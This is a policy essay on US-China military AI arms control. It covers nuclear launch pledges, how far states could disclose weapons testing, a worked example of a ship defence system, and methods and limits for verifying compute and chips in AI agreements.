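China has endorsed the nuclear pledge and helped to write it, since the Lima sentence was a joint affirmation. It is harder to judge whether it has written the pledge into its doctrine. China called for human control of weapons in its 2025 white paper, but a public policy paper is not an order to its missile forces, and China abstained on the resolution that asked for published nuclear doctrine.

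The United States has not fully bought in either. It has kept its promise under two presidents but voted against the same resolution. Neither country has visibly given anything up for the pledge, and Russia has not endorsed it. Bessent's broader version ranks near the bottom of the scale because the two governments have published nothing for China to endorse.

The nuclear pledge could become harder to keep if faster missiles cut the time for a decision from, say, 30 minutes to 10. Officers would then want software to make more of the judgments. If a government refused and instead paid to protect its leaders and communications so that the leaders had longer to decide, that would be strong evidence of buy-in.

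### A pledge that nobody can check

Outsiders cannot see whether a missile force has an automatic launch mode. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the pledge is worthless.

This objection is weaker for automatic launch than for other uses of AI. An automatic system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A state that built one secretly would risk a mistaken launch and lose most of the deterrent benefit, and announcing the system would mean admitting that it had broken its word. Secrecy is more tempting with warning software and target lists, which save time whether or not the enemy knows about them. An unverified promise is therefore more believable for the final nuclear decision than for the broader promise Bessent described.

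Officials can also cite the pledge in arguments inside their own government. A Chinese officer who proposed automatic launch would have to contradict Xi. Outsiders rarely learn about such arguments, so they cannot measure how much difference the pledge makes.

But vague wording can do harm. A government could defend an officer who spends 18 seconds on each target by pointing out that a human was involved.

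Officials also need a text to cite, because a television interview will not persuade a general who doubts that Xi agreed to anything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they could publish a sentence in English and Chinese. It might require approval for any attack on the other side's forces from a person who has the time and information to refuse. They would need an exception for missile defences, which may have to fire before anyone can review the decision. Both militaries would find this harder to accept than the Lima sentence, because it would cover weapons they expect to use.

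## Openness about testing, and the difficulty of checking compliance

A rule that a person must approve every attack would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval may look the same as one that does not. The difference is in the software, which an operator can copy, hide or change in minutes.

Nuclear inspectors had physical objects to check. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which take months to build and stay in place. Missiles that looked alike were harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement.

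AI has no equivalent of the neutron count. Even an inspector who obtained a system's code would struggle to predict its behaviour. In the 2021 CNAS panel discussion *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained that modern systems work by multiplying millions or billions of numbers, and that looking at them does not show why a system acted as it did. Researchers are learning to interpret these numbers, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

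Openness about testing is more promising, because a state can explain how it decides a weapon is safe without revealing how the weapon works.

### What the 2023 workshop proposed

In 2023, OpenAI and a security research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on CBMs for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out the workshop's proposals. The table compares them with what is publicly known of later dealings between the United States and China.

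| Proposal | Purpose | Since tried by the two governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | To ask who or what caused an event | Agreed in September 2026, with no known use |
| Incident sharing | To report failures and near misses | Partly: the new channel is for AI incidents, but there is no shared database |
| System cards | To publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | No; companies publish them |
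| Watermarks and records of origin | To show that AI made an image or text | No |
| Joint attacks on models to find flaws, and table-top exercises | To expose dangers and rehearse crises | Only among unofficial experts |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | To test models in the same way | Planned for November 2026, with no public result |

Bessent expected the planned exchange of testing methods to cover the testing of advanced models "before their release" and ways to keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Militaries do not release their targeting software, so the two governments could carry out this plan in full without discussing how either military tests anything.

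The workshop's participants could not say what would persuade reluctant states to join. They suggested offering shared data and testing facilities to states that accept monitoring, but doubted this would tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

### What a military could disclose

Publishing the rules for approving weapons is the least revealing step. The Pentagon did this in 2012 with Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute told the CNAS panel that the United States had drawn a lot of criticism for going first, but that the directive was still an important act of transparency. American officials also encourage other states to review the legality of new weapons, though CNAS notes that they do not share their own reviews of specific weapons.

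A rival can exploit very little in such a policy, but it also cannot tell whether officers follow it. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states also name the officials who approve AI systems and list the capabilities that need extra approval. If officials are named, a rival knows whom to question after an accident. The list of capabilities is more sensitive because it may contain clues about what the military is building.

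Testing standards reveal more, because they set out which tests a system must pass and how well. In its 2021 report, CNAS warns that if this measure succeeds, a rival that learns to test its weapons properly will also have better weapons. CNAS leaves open whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an unreliable one. The unreliable one is probably more dangerous in peacetime, when the two navies meet often and neither wants a fight, but the reliable one could be more dangerous in a war.

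A state can fake a testing standard by announcing it and then granting exceptions. Even honest disclosure may not reassure anyone. If the Pentagon described its current procedures accurately, for example, it would have to mention the board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

Sharing civilian safety research is harder to fake, because the other side can try the methods. Toner's example is the permissive action link, a lock that controls who can use a nuclear weapon. She said the United States gave this technology to the Soviets because nobody wanted a rogue Soviet officer to be able to fire a nuclear weapon. CNAS compares joint research on AI safety to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

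Researchers disagree about how much such research would help an enemy. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety and performance are separate lines of research, so states can share one and withhold the other. CNAS worries that knowledge about AI is too general for that. Both can be right, depending on the method. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more powerful, but a technique that helps a drone recognise ships in fog helps it both avoid ferries and hit destroyers. Rivals could begin by sharing methods that improve safety without improving performance, such as reliable ways to stop a drone.

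In a table-top exercise, officials or experts act out a crisis and discuss what they would do. This discloses how they reason, and a rival could learn what would make them back down or shoot. Participants can also pretend to be more cautious or more aggressive than they are. Even if everyone hides their real plans, the exercise may still expose a misunderstanding that neither side knew about. Allies already run related exercises, such as Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated centre's cyber exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. But Shoker and colleagues warn that rivals who distrust each other find even simulations hard to organise.

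In a shared evaluation, both sides run their systems through the same test. For example, they could use a common set of images to measure how often ship-recognition software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, then exchange scores without sharing the software. A state could cheat by training its system on the test images, but a neutral laboratory could prevent this by keeping some images secret. The laboratory could not prevent a state from submitting a safer version of its system than the one it uses. The choice of images might also reveal what each navy finds difficult to recognise, and American export rules restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information.

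### Three levels of disclosure for a ship's defences

Suppose an American destroyer has a defence system that identifies approaching missiles, drones and aircraft and can fire on them without waiting for the crew. Such systems can contribute to deadly mistakes. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Shoker and colleagues recount that the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement.

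The United States would like to reassure China that its destroyer will not fire on Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake, without revealing information that would help China sink the ship. The table compares three levels of disclosure, using invented details.

| Level | What the United States discloses | Reassurance for China | Value to an attacker | Can it be faked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The system passed a review, and only the captain can switch on automatic firing | Little | Almost none | Easily |
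| Summary | In 5,000 tests with harmless aircraft, the system wrongly chose to fire twice; aircraft that stay 20 kilometres away and answer the radio are safe | Considerable | Some | Partly, by leaving out bad tests |
| Full results | Every test, sorted by weather, height and direction | Greatest | Very high | With difficulty, though the ship may carry different software |

Suppose the full results show that the system stops 95% of missiles overall, but only 70% of those that fly low in heavy rain. If each missile's chance of getting through is independent of the others, an attacker who fires ten without knowing this has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who knows it can wait for heavy rain and fire ten low-flying missiles, which raises the chance to about 97%.

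*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin made to train software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

The summary is the best of the three because it separates two kinds of error. In peacetime, China mainly needs to know how often the system fires on something harmless, while an attacker wants to know how often it fails to stop a missile. The United States can publish the first figure and keep the second secret.

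The two errors are partly linked, however. A system that almost never fires by mistake may need strong evidence before it fires, so an attacker could guess that it reacts late. Disclosing some safety rules would also show an attacker how to look harmless. If the United States announced that the system ignores aircraft broadcasting a civilian code, an attacker could broadcast that code. Telling Chinese pilots how far away to stay is safer, because an aircraft that keeps its distance is easier to defend against, whatever its intentions.

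The United States could also let Chinese officers watch a test and give them a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but doesn't reveal how the program works. Toner compares such methods to an airport sniffer dog, which checks a suitcase without the guard seeing inside. But a Chinese inspector would later have to board the destroyer and trust its computer to report the fingerprint of the program it was running. Neither navy is likely to allow that soon.

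### Checking computers, chips and people

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly concerned the largest civilian models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks:

- security features inside AI chips, which could log what the chips run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
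- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until engineers solve many remaining problems. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

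Military AI systems can be very small. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than the Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. An agreement that monitored only big data centres would miss these models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detection gets harder as data centres get smaller. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one trial, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward sign. If a state hides its sites, even those with 10,000 to 100,000 chips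 may escape detection.

The methods differ in how well they would carry over to armed forces.

| Method | Large commercial data centres | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Find most undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts | Useful only if a military trains very large models |
| Tracking and screening chip sales | Practical, because few companies make advanced chips | Weak, because many weapons can use modest chips |
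| Inspection of logs | Could show which model ran, if inspectors trust the chips | Could help after an accident, if the owner shares an unaltered extract |
| Secure hardware | Promising but unfinished | Could confirm a software version, but inspectors need access to the weapon |
| Site visits | Possible now | Possible at test ranges and factories, with consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start within a year | Possible, but a soldier who talks may face trial for treason |
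| National intelligence | Already in use | Already in use, but hard to show to others |

Other recent work confirms that much of this depends on known sites and willing owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as usable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. It cites earlier research that found the strictest audits, with surprise visits and constant monitoring for deception, were not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record what passes between a data centre and the outside world, but does not address undeclared computers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the main check before a sale is whether the buyer's declared use fits its business. A front company with a plausible business could pass that check and then hand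 the chips to an army.

Engineers and officers are the most promising source of information about military programmes, because they know what the software does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year, and proposes asylum for whistleblowers and interviews in neutral places. But an American or Chinese officer who came forward would be taking a huge risk, and neither government is likely to let the other question its weapons engineers, so in practice each side would rely on its spies.

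The two fields overlap where armies use commercial models. Monitoring a data centre might show that a company had trained a powerful model under agreed rules, but it would not show what a military contractor did with a copy afterwards, since adapting a model can take far less computing power than training it.

### Whether partial checks are enough

One response is that, for now, states can agree only on norms that require little sacrifice and that nobody can verify. Such norms can still be useful. Michael Horowitz pointed out on the CNAS panel that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system but helped create a strong norm against these weapons. Vignard argued against waiting for better verification methods, which may take years to develop.

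Horowitz conceded that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification may have made violations more likely, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention existed, which Horowitz thought was easy because it had nuclear weapons and saw no need for biological ones. An unverified norm is safest when a state would give up the weapon anyway, and few governments see military AI that way.

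The alternative view is that partial checks are enough where both sides fear accidents more than cheating. In the earlier testing example, a state that fielded a system early brought 2 units of expected harm on itself. Suppose it also suffers a penalty of 10 if its rival catches it, and that its rival is testing properly. If fielding early gains it 3, it does better to test whenever the chance of being caught is above 10%, because at 10% the expected loss, 2 + (10% × 10), equals the gain. If the gain is 8, the chance must be above 60%. Weak checks can therefore support a rule that is nearly in a state's own interest, but not one that demands a large sacrifice.

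China's record on a 2015 cyber agreement is a useful test of both views. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. CNAS says China complied poorly but gives no figures, and the record is more mixed. Security researchers saw Chinese break-ins fall sharply, but the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

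Companies could often detect a break-in, but it was harder to prove who had ordered it, or that its purpose was commercial gain rather than ordinary intelligence, which the agreement did not forbid. In terms of the example, the gain was large, the penalty was uncertain, and the thief ran little risk of an accident that would harm itself. The threat of American sanctions may have led to some restraint for a while, but Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces in those years could also explain the fall.

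The cyber agreement therefore gives reason to doubt that states would keep promises to restrict secret and advantageous uses of software, such as a limit on how many targets an AI system may propose. It is much weaker evidence about rules for encounters, where a collision could damage both sides' ships and each side can watch what the other does. Openness about testing falls between these cases, because a rival cannot confirm most of what a military discloses but can notice when a weapon behaves differently from the description.

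The two navies could try this with one ship-defence system each. At their maritime talks, they would exchange one-page descriptions of when automatic firing is permitted, how approaching aircraft should behave, and which tests the system passed. The PLA prefers secrecy and might not agree even to this, so the first version might leave out the test results. Pilots on both sides could still check part of the description on ordinary patrols, for instance whether the ship gives the promised radio warning.
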